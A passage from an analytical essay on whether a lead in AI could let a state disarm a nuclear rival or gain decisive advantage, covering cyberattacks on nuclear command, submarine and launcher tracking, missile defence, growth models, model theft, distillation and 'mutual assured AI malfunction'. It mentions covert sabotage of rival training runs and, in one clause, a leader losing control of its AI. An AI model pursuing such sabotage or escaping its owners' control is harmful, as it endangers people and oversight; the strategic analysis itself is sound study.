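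A delay of minutes makes little difference to a submarine that can wait underwater for weeks. British submarines carry a handwritten "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which tells the captain what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. Russia has a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Winter-Levy says it is designed to retaliate automatically, but Pimpale says it transfers launch authority to officers in a bunker. Pimpale cites a retired Soviet general who said that planners had rejected full automation as too dangerous. In either case, Russia might still launch its missiles after Moscow was destroyed. A cyberattack on command systems therefore mostly delays retaliation, and the attacker has to find and destroy the remaining weapons during the delay.

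Nobody has publicly shown that a state can break into another's launch network, although a state that had done so would keep it secret. The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, bunkers and radio stations. Some of its software is old and probably has serious flaws. Many of its computers are not connected to the internet, but Stuxnet crossed a similar gap to reach Iran's centrifuges. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and the hardest to assess.

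The cheapest protection is an order that doesn't depend on a computer network, such as a sealed letter. Fearon also suggests separating command networks more strictly from others and using printed tables of random codes. Buried cables could keep silos in contact with their commanders, and at some point it would be cheaper for the attacker to hit the silos than to find all the cables. Governments are building AI into nuclear command, which may weaken this protection. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that this could link the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons.

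A cyberattack meant to prevent nuclear retaliation could help cause it if the target's submarines carry letters of last resort. A captain who loses contact with home may take the silence as evidence that the country has been destroyed, and the letter may order a retaliatory strike.

### Finding submarines

To destroy a submarine, an attacker has to know where it is at the moment of the strike. Seawater blocks radar and most radio waves, so navies mainly listen for submarines. Modern ones are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other underwater.

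A submarine's last known position quickly becomes less useful. An hour after it was last detected, a submarine moving at 5 knots (just over 9 kilometres an hour) could be anywhere in a circle of about 270 square kilometres. After a day, the circle covers about 155,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Greece.

AI could help find submarines by combining many weak signals. Besides sonar, Winter-Levy mentions sensors that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar that might pick up faint wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could carry some of the sensors. Aschenbrenner expects networks of such sensors to find even the quietest submarines now in service.

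The number of sensors an attacker needs depends strongly on how far each one can detect a submarine. To watch 100 million square kilometres of ocean, a little over a quarter of the total, it would need about 320,000 sensors with a range of 10 kilometres, or about 8 million with a range of 2 kilometres. An economy with rapidly multiplying robot factories could probably build either number. Keeping the sensors powered and in contact would be harder, especially in waters patrolled by the rival, which could remove or destroy them.

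The defender can also use decoys. An underwater loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine costs far less than a submarine, and each convincing decoy gives the attacker another object to track. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home, where their own ships and sensors can protect them. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships could not follow. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

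### Finding mobile launchers

AI would probably be more useful for finding mobile launchers than submarines. Satellites and aircraft already collect more images than human analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where they can be photographed to train a model to recognise them. Satellite radar can also produce images through cloud and at night.

In the unclassified studies that Winter-Levy describes, the attacker finds roughly where a launcher is and then bombards the whole area with nuclear weapons. A launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in about 220 square kilometres 10 minutes after the last sighting, and anywhere in about 2,000 square kilometres after half an hour. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, covering the smaller area takes about 8 warheads and the larger one about 70. Real launchers mostly keep to roads,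 which reduces these numbers, but a launcher that drives twice as fast still forces the attacker to cover four times the area.

Other low-tech countermeasures besides faster trucks include tunnels, nets over roads, and decoy trucks. If a state has 100 launchers and 900 decoys, an attacker who cannot tell them apart has to destroy all 1,000 vehicles. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites, though this would be very provocative.

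Edward Geist of RAND goes further, arguing that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be *computationally intractable*, meaning that the calculation grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far, and caution is warranted because problems that are intractable to solve exactly can still have good approximate solutions. Delivery companies, for example, find very good routes every day, although finding the best one is intractable. Approximation is less useful to an attacker, who cannot accept a few missed launchers and whose opponent will deliberately make the problem as hard as possible.

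Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective. For example, an AI could plan the movements of decoys so that they behave exactly like real launchers. A state with much worse AI than its rival would benefit less, but a truck under a net is still hard to see, even for a highly intelligent person or machine.

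### Sabotage by small robots

Aschenbrenner suggests that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind an enemy's lines, find its nuclear forces and sabotage them. The drones would have to travel a long way, get past guards and barriers, stay hidden until the signal and then act together.

Today's small drones are a long way from being able to disarm a nuclear power. The Black Hornet 3, a military reconnaissance drone that weighs 33 grams, flies for about 25 minutes and has a range of about 2 kilometres. Drones of this size would need something larger to bring them close to their targets, and each could carry only a few grams of explosive. That might damage an antenna or an aircraft's sensors, but it would not break through the lid of a missile silo, which can weigh 100 tonnes. The drones also could not reach a submarine at sea.

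Ukraine has shown that larger drones can do serious damage to part of a nuclear force. In June 2025 it attacked several Russian airbases with more than 100 drones smuggled in by truck, damaging or destroying bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Bombers are the easiest part of Russia's nuclear force to reach, and these were parked in the open. Closed hangars, nets and more guards would have prevented much of the damage at modest cost.

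Large numbers also make secrecy harder. If an attacker hides a million small drones in a rival's country, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of being found, the rival will find about 10 on average and almost certainly at least one. A single unexplained machine near a missile base could put the whole force on alert. Smuggling works better for a state that wants to retaliate, because it needs only a few devices to succeed. Fearon suggests that a state worried about losing its missiles could hide nuclear weapons inside its rival's territory, though this would be extremely dangerous.

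### Missile defence

If a first strike destroyed most of an arsenal, a missile shield would only need to stop the missiles that were left. In the example of 100 launchers, each with one single-warhead missile, an attacker might have a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher and a 90 percent chance of shooting down each missile that survives. Each launcher would then have a 0.5 percent chance of landing a warhead. The chance that none gets through would be 0.995^100, or about 61 percent, compared with 0.6 percent without the shield. If the shield had a 99 percent chance of stopping each surviving missile, the chance that none gets through would be about 95 percent. Pimpale therefore considers missile defence essential to a disarming strike.

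Current missile defences are far too small to stop a large nuclear strike. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all, assuming that the misses were independent. One submarine could launch many times as many warheads.

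Aschenbrenner cites the 2024 attack in which Israel and its allies stopped nearly all of about 300 Iranian missiles and drones. Most of these were drones and cruise missiles, which are much slower than intercontinental nuclear missiles. Those travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrive within half an hour. The Iranian warheads were also conventional, so Israel could tolerate a few getting through.

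Pimpale expects robot factories to make missile defence work by producing thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He proposes thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit, which he thinks AI could make affordable. At any moment, most of those in orbit would be too far away to reach a missile after launch. If one in 500 were close enough, 200 of the 100,000 would be available. A rival could overwhelm them by firing many missiles from one region at the same time.

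Decoys are a cheaper way to overwhelm missile defenses. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If nine convincing balloons accompany each warhead, the defender needs ten times as many interceptors. AI might learn to distinguish balloons from warheads by small differences in heat or movement, but it would need reliable data on the rival's decoys, and the rival could conceal its tests or fake the results.

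A state can also bypass missile defences entirely. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that is supposed to travel thousands of kilometres underwater. Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect version of that system would not stop a torpedo heading for a port.

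### Combining the methods

None of these methods would be enough alone, so the strongest case for a disarming strike combines them. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could put deterrence at risk. His scenario is set in the mid-2030s, when AI can do most programming and much of engineering design but isn't necessarily superintelligent. He thinks only the United States or China could attempt to disarm a nuclear power this way, and that it would take two to five years once one of them had a sufficient lead.

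Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind of disarming strike. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, he says, so the attacker would mainly have to find a handful of submarines. The attacker would destroy everything else within minutes, use cyberattacks to slow the response, and rely on missile defence to stop any missiles that survived. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which he thinks might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to attack.

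This is a much more serious argument than Aschenbrenner's, because Pimpale relies mostly on known technology and specifies what each part has to do. An important weakness is that the plan needs surprise, and the rival would notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit. The rival could then keep more submarines at sea and move its launchers out of their garrisons, which would make tracking them all much harder. Pimpale accepts that defenders have good countermeasures but expects the side with better AI to overcome them faster. That may be true of software, but it is less convincing for nets and decoys, which the defender can build quickly and the attacker may need new satellites to defeat.

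Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that rivals have time to react when a state fills the ocean with sensors or builds a huge missile shield, but may have no warning when a state suddenly gets much better at analysing the data it already collects. The most worrying development would therefore be a breakthrough in finding launchers or submarines from existing satellite images and sonar recordings, since the owner of the weapons might still believe they were hidden.

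Even then, a leader would have to trust the AI enough to start a nuclear war. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept an AI system's conclusion that every Chinese weapon had been located. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, although a mistake would have done it far less damage then than it would today. This is some evidence of restraint, but a government that believed its rival was about to gain permanent control of the world might take greater risks.

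Nobody can rule out methods that people have not thought of yet. Aschenbrenner gives the example of "remotely deactivating all the nukes". Fearon replies that if one may assume any ability that the laws of physics allow, there is no way to plan against it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) objects that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. That is true, but it is a reason to be uncertain about superintelligence rather than evidence that it could disarm anyone.

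### When a state fears for its weapons

A state can behave dangerously if it believes it might be vulnerable, even if it is not. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, warned that even if a state never intended to use its ability to find an opponent's weapons, the opponent could not be sure of that. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, similarly argues that AI that can reliably find submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

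Suppose a government receives a warning of a nuclear attack that may be false. Let *q* be the probability that the warning is real, *L* the harm of waiting if it is real, and *W* the harm of firing if it is false. Firing looks better than waiting when

q × L > (1 − q) × W, which is the same as q > W / (W + L)

If most of the country's weapons would survive an attack, it would lose little by waiting, so L is small. If W is nine times L, the government should fire only if it is more than 90 percent sure that it is under attack. If it believes an attack would destroy its whole deterrent, L might rise to equal W, and the threshold would fall to 50 percent. Real leaders don't make such calculations and might wait whatever the odds, but the example shows how fear of being disarmed can make a false alarm more dangerous.

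There have been false alarms of nuclear attack. During Jimmy Carter's presidency, his national security adviser was told by phone one night that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from calling Carter when he was told in a second call that it was a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet satellite detected sunlight reflected by clouds and falsely reported a missile launch.

The United States has generally preferred to wait for a confirmed nuclear explosion before launching its land-based missiles. Russia and China seem to be moving towards launching earlier. A Russian policy announced in 2024 allows the use of nuclear weapons if there is reliable information that a massive air and space attack is crossing the border, and a Chinese military document describes launching before enemy warheads land. The Pentagon estimates that China also expanded its arsenal from just over 200 warheads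 in 2020 to about 600 in 2025. AI is not the main reason for these changes, but SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that the fear of falling behind in AI could push states further towards launching on warning.

Measures that protect a nuclear deterrent can cause accidents. Mobile launchers that drive faster crash more often. Submarines that communicate less are harder to find but harder to call back. If a government lets lower-ranking officers fire without an order from the capital, an attack on the capital no longer prevents retaliation, but more people can start a nuclear war by mistake. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, writing for LawAI in 2025, expect that states would adopt high-risk strategies like these if advanced AI threatened their ability to retaliate.

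Conventional wars could create the same pressure. An attacker that used drones and cyberattacks to blind a rival's air defences might also hit radars or communications that serve its nuclear forces, and the rival could not easily tell whether this was an accident or the start of a disarming strike. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that autonomous weapons could provoke nuclear retaliation by attacking such targets. It also says that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan, though that war did not become nuclear.

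Fearon thinks a deliberate disarming strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Hiding more weapons before a crisis would reduce this danger, because a government confident that it could retaliate later has less reason to fire now. Moving them during a crisis is riskier, because submarines leaving port and launchers leaving their garrisons look much the same whether a state is protecting its weapons or preparing to use them.

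## How large a lead would be decisive

A country can lead in AI models, in the AI its armed forces use, or in industrial output, and a lead in one doesn't guarantee a lead in the others. Forecasts of a decisive advantage usually start with a lead in models and assume that it will produce the other two. How large those other leads become depends on how fast the leader can build and how soon its rival catches up.

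### Models, armed forces and factories

Bauschard points out that an American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. He argues that a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by letting it attack weapons systems in ways the other cannot detect or repair.

Before armed forces can use a new model, they have to connect it to their sensors and weapons, test it and retrain people. If one country develops a capability nine months before its rival but takes two years to put it into service, while the rival takes one year, the rival's forces will have it three months earlier.

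Gupta and Reddie think narrower systems, such as those that combine sensor data or assess damage, matter more in battle than the best general-purpose model. Companies may also restrict how armed forces use their models. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) treats that year's public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a sign that a supplier's rules can limit a government's choices. It recommends systems that let the military replace one company's model with another's.

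A lead in models can become a practical advantage much faster in software than in drones. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, whose terms excluded Chinese and Russian companies. American companies with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed from their software, relative to the excluded companies. Outside researchers then found less to report in that code and moved on to code the model had not checked, so part of the benefit spread to other software. This is good evidence that better models can quickly improve cyber defence, but it is little guide to drones, which still have to be manufactured.

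### What a two-year head start is worth

Suppose two countries have equal economies, and one automates its industry two years before the other. If an automated economy doubles every *T* years, and the follower barely grows until it automates too, the leader's output will be 2^(2/T) times the follower's. Binder gets his fourfold advantage this way, from a doubling time of one year. The advantage is much smaller if growth is slower or the follower starts with more industry:

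| Doubling time | Leader's output compared with an equal follower's | Compared with a follower that starts three times as large | Head start needed to match the larger follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 years |
| 20 months | 2.3 times | 0.8 times | 2.6 years |
| 3 years | 1.6 times | 0.5 times | 4.8 years |

The threefold base is only an illustration. If the leader's output doubles every year, the larger follower still has three-quarters as much output when it starts to automate after two years without growth. At the slower growth rates, it still has more output than the leader at that point.

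Once both economies double at the same rate, the ratio between them stops changing. If the leader starts with 100 units of output and doubles it every year, while the follower stays at 300 for two years and then also doubles yearly, the leader is ahead by 400 units to 300 after two years, 800 to 600 after three, and 3,200 to 2,400 after five. Its lead is one third each time. The margin in units keeps growing, but so does the number of defences the follower can build.

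The fourfold advantage would also take years to appear, because electricity output in Binder's model doubles after about four years and again after two more. Six years after starting, the leader would have four times its original supply. An otherwise equal rival that started two years later would have twice its original supply, so the leader's advantage would be only two to one.

A lead in output keeps widening only if growth itself accelerates. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this with the equation

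Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where *Y₀* is a country's initial output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. A country that is twice as large grows twice as fast. With k = 0.1, a country that starts at 2 reaches 10 after four years, while one that starts at 1 reaches about 1.7, so the ratio between them rises from 2 to 6. Half a year later it is 11. The larger country's output becomes infinite after five years, so the equation can describe only a limited period before something runs short. But an argument for an ever-growing industrial lead needs something like this acceleration, and a steady doubling time of one year doesn't provide it.

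### The Gulf War comparison

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He puts that advantage at 20 to 30 years of military technology, including guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences, yet the ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

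Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, agrees that the coalition's victory over Iraq was extraordinarily one-sided but denies that technology alone explains it. The US Marines mostly fought in 1960s tanks without thermal sights or modern armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army, which had newer ones, even though some of the Iraqi divisions the Marines met fought back. At an Army training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with the newer tanks almost always lost to a skilled opposing force using simulated Soviet-made tanks. Biddle also disputes that the two sides were about equal in numbers, since the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis overall, though not in several of the most important battles.

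He argues that Iraqi mistakes exposed targets to the coalition's technology, and that coalition troops were skilled enough to exploit those mistakes. Iraq's elite Republican Guard put its tanks behind loose piles of sand, which revealed their positions and did not stop incoming shells. Its forward observers also failed to warn of the American advance, so many crews were probably outside their tanks when the shooting started.

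Biddle tests this explanation with computer simulations of a battle called 73 Easting, in which analysts changed the two sides' equipment and behaviour:

| Change from the real battle | American vehicles lost in the simulation |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning but do not dig in properly | About 2 |
| Iraqis do both | Almost 50 |
| Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
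| Americans have no thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| Americans arrive in a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

In that simulation, the Americans lost almost 50 vehicles, more than 70 percent of their force, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30, although the Americans kept all their technology. But an Iraqi force that corrected only one of its mistakes still lost badly, so good technology leaves an opponent very little room for error.

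These are simulations of a single desert battle, and Biddle acknowledges that they cannot match the realism of actual events. Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, also emphasises the equipment and superior training of American and British ground troops, and calls air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory.

Biddle concludes that advanced technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but matters much less between equally skilled ones. If so, the Gulf War is weak evidence that a similar technological lead would bring an easy victory over a competent great power. However, China's military may not be that competent. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), Chinese military writers mentioned the need for better personnel, but their main lesson from the war was about technology and joint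 operations.

Biddle's argument is also less convincing for a much larger gap. Digging in hid tanks from thermal sights in 1991, but it might not hide them from thousands of small drones searching every trench. AI could also change how many mistakes armies make. A follower with slightly older AI could use it to check its positions and plan its warnings, which would remove some of the errors a leader needs to exploit. The leader would use its better AI to look for the remaining errors.

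### What shortens a lead

Theft could end a lead in models quickly, because a model's parameters are files that a thief can copy. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe five security levels, the highest of which would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three and are very unlikely to reach level four or five within a few months.

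The thief would still need computers to run the model. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes that China's shortage of computing power might prevent it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. A country with a fifth of the leader's computing power could run only about a fifth as many copies. That would matter less for planning one cyber operation than for automating a whole country's research.

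A rival can also download open-weight models without stealing anything. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that Chinese open-weight models have largely caught up with American ones in the middle of the market, while American companies still lead on the hardest reasoning tests. It describes the American lead as temporary. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.

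Some of that narrowing may be misleading. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 within a year, partly because the best models were already close to the maximum score. A lag of a few months can also mean a substantial difference on harder work. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six months behind can complete tasks only about 40 percent as long as those the leading model can complete.

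Another method is *distillation*, in which a developer sends many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges. It attributed roughly 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train its Kimi K3 model.

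A model trained by distillation learns from situations that the original model got into, but it makes different mistakes and ends up in situations for which it has no examples. A model that learned by trial and error has practised recovering from its own mistakes. Distillation therefore probably helps a follower more with short questions than with long operations, where one early error can spoil the rest. AI companies can also limit distillation by blocking suspicious accounts, although every check risks annoying ordinary customers.

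Slow military adoption also shortens a lead, because the follower catches up while the leader's armed forces are still testing and buying new systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 analysis by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who used the history of earlier general-purpose technologies to argue that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. This argument is stronger for weapons than for hacking, because an intelligence agency can hack with computers it already has.

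### What lengthens a lead

The most important way to lengthen a lead is to use AI to speed up AI research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. When progress is faster, the same delay produces a larger gap in capability. If the length of task that models could complete doubled every month, a six-month lag would mean a 64-fold difference, compared with 2.4-fold at a doubling time of 4.7 months.

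Amadori and colleagues find that people who believe in a decisive advantage expect a point after which the leader can keep or widen its lead indefinitely. This requires AI progress to keep accelerating. If each improvement takes more resources than the last, the leader slows down first and the follower catches up, especially if it can copy the leader's work. Nobody knows how soon these diminishing returns would begin once AI did most of the research.

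Automated research might also reduce leaks. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects spying to become much harder once AI systems do the work and no humans know the important secrets. They also think that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or embargoed it. This seems too confident, because people would still have to run the data centres and build the machines, and hackers could still steal secrets that exist only on computers.

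American controls on chip exports limit how many models China can train and run. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that these controls restrict sales of Nvidia's most capable chips but do not stop Chinese open-weight models from spreading around the world. In June 2026 the United States extended export controls to advanced AI models and allowed their release to selected partners, according to sources cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). That should make the models harder to distill, but also reduce foreign sales somewhat.

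Investment also favours the United States, where private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, though these figures exclude government spending. Aschenbrenner nonetheless warned in 2024 against dismissing China. He estimated that one Chinese AI chip was only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip in performance per dollar, and noted that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. If electricity rather than chips came to limit the largest data centres, China could have the advantage.

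A leader could also use cyber operations to slow its rival's AI research, which Delaney lists among the ways a large lead might become decisive. If sabotage cost the rival three months of progress each year, a lead of six months would become a year after two years. Even an unproven claim to have tampered with a model might make its owner afraid to use it for military work. But a follower can sabotage the leader as well, and it has a stronger reason to take the risk. Such a campaign would also have to last for years against a victim that knew it was under attack.

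### The debate over a decisive advantage

People mean different things by a decisive advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an advantage large enough to achieve "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the leader must be able to keep its position indefinitely. Delaney says a country has a decisive advantage if it would almost certainly get its way, and an overwhelming one if it would also suffer negligible losses. A country with a decisive but not overwhelming advantage could still hesitate to use it against a rival with a few nuclear weapons left.

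Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that reaching some level of AI first would be decisive. If AI develops through many small steps, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would therefore have to get far ahead, which they think theft, distillation or sabotage could prevent. A sudden acceleration of AI research could open a large gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. They don't consider these arguments conclusive, and AI that greatly improved its owner's security would weaken the one about theft.

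Delaney agrees that the size of the gap matters more than any threshold. He thinks automated research could turn a small lead into a large one, which the leader could convert into economic, industrial and eventually military superiority. If progress were slow, the United States might never get far enough ahead, and if it were very fast, China might not notice in time to respond. His main reason for doubt is that nuclear weapons would remain very hard to neutralise.

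Forethought argues that a lead could become decisive without a war. If growth accelerated, a country or trading bloc with more than half the world's output could stop trading with the others and leave them further and further behind. The United States and its allies together have more than half. The United States alone has about a quarter, so other countries could outgrow it by trading with one another. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise could take the United States alone to about 70 percent.

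No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce output at first. Forethought gives the hypothetical example of output falling to a third of its previous level everywhere, in which case the largest economy would remain the largest. But a country that lost access to chipmaking machines, or to motors and magnets, could lose much more output than its rivals.

The spread of technology is a bigger obstacle. Rivals can take apart any robot they buy, and even announcing that a method works helps others reproduce it. American AI companies would also want to sell to foreign factories, because much of the machinery and most of the workers are abroad. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. Allies might hesitate to join that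 effort, because a majority that left other countries behind could later do the same to some of its own members.

This is a more plausible route to dominance than a victory within months, but it gives other countries years to oppose it. Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility that they would use force to stop it.

### American models and Chinese factories

The United States could keep the best models while China, which already dominates the supply of many robot and drone parts, keeps the better factories. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought discuss whether a country could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the industrial one, and whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in building quickly. Such a government can clear land and direct investment more easily, though it can also choose the wrong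 factories to build.

A shorter doubling time soon outweighs a head start. Suppose the United States automates first, but permits and missing suppliers mean its robot-building capacity doubles only every 20 months. China automates a year later and doubles its capacity every year. Even if both started with 100 units of capacity, five years after the United States began it would have 800 units and China would have 1,600. If China had started with 300 units, it would have 4,800.

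Better American AI could still make up for some of this by designing better weapons, but a larger economy alone doesn't bring a large technological lead. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. That fits a world in which output doubles every 30 years and technology improves along with it. But American GDP is about eight times Britain's, or three doublings, and the United States is not 90 years ahead of Britain in technology. A country that doubled its economy by building more of the same robots would have more weapons, but not necessarily better ones.

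Rendall and colleagues find that China's public behavior does not clearly suggest it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. Delaney writes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. China has lost little by concentrating on factories if the doubters are right, but if they are wrong, it could have the factories and lack the AI to run them without people.

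In a war between the United States and China, the United States would be better placed for a short campaign that relied on hacking, and China for a long one in which both sides had to replace millions of drones. Each could try to remove the other's advantage, China by stealing AI models and the United States by building factories with its allies. A stolen model could be running within days if the computers were ready, while a new robot factory in most Western countries takes at least two years to build.

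## How governments respond to the prospect

The prospect of a decisive advantage can change what governments do long before anyone has one. A state that expects to fall behind may want to attack while it still can. A state that expects to lead may fear such an attack and hurry or hide its work. So far, the United States and China have been building AI into their armed forces and competing over chips while negotiating about accidents.

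### Acting before the balance shifts

In 1995 Fearon explained how an expected shift in power can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. Two states may be able to agree on terms that both prefer to fighting, but if one will soon be much stronger, the other cannot hold it to those terms later. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*.

Suppose a state thinks its rival has a 30 percent chance of gaining a decisive lead, and a 50 percent chance of using such a lead to subdue it. If being subdued counts as a loss of 100, waiting has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15. Sabotage might have a 60 percent chance of preventing the lead, which would reduce the expected loss to 6. If sabotage also has a 5 percent chance of starting a war as bad as being subdued, that adds 5, for a total of 11. Sabotage therefore has a lower expected loss than waiting, even though the state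 thinks there is an 85 percent chance that its rival would never have subdued it.

Small changes to the numbers can reverse the choice:

| Change to the example | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 11 |
| Sabotage has a 20% chance of starting a war | 15 | 26 |
| Sabotage has only a 20% chance of preventing the lead | 15 | 17 |
| A rival with a decisive lead has only a 10% chance of using it | 3 | 6.2 |

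A country leading in AI could remove its rivals' reason to attack by convincingly promising restraint. Delaney doubts that the United States could convince China of such a promise, because ordinary international pressure would no longer work on a country with a decisive advantage. He considers one possible exception, in which the United States builds a rule into its AI models that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He expects American leaders to be reluctant to accept this constraint. China would also have to trust that every copy obeyed the rule, including copies it had never seen.

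The weaker state has less need of such a promise if it is confident that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack.

The decision depends on what the weaker state believes, which may be wrong. If the true chance of a decisive lead were 5 percent instead of 30, the expected loss would be 2.5 from waiting and 6 from sabotage. A government that believed the higher figure would still choose sabotage. Forecasts like Aschenbrenner's could therefore help cause a war even if they are false.

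States have often considered preventive attacks without making them. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and both Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The cases are few, but they suggest that governments are much more cautious when the target could retaliate against their cities.

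### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the same fear could keep the peace. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. In their view, a state that races for superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it, so the rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. A state that expects this has little reason to race. They argue that the major AI powers are already in this situation and that governments should try to make it more stable.

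They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spying on the rival's AI developers and their facilities.
2. Covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run so that the finished model performs poorly.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including attacks on many data centres or threats to targets unrelated to AI.

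Hendrycks and colleagues expect that the lower steps will be enough and that physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They also list conditions that would make the arrangement safer. Each side should know what the other is prepared to do, so that it doesn't mistake a cyberattack on one data centre for the start of a war. Governments should put large data centres far from cities, stop the smuggling of AI chips to reckless regimes, and let rivals inspect enough to tell a dangerous project from a chatbot service. They should also agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

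If a company leaves its systems open to Chinese government hackers so that they can sabotage a dangerous project, the same hackers can steal the model, and less capable groups may get in too. This conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues' other aim of keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, which requires companies to have much better security.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate, so it can wait until it has been attacked, but a state that relies on MAIM has to attack first, based on a forecast of what a rival's software will be able to do.

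### Whether the threat would work

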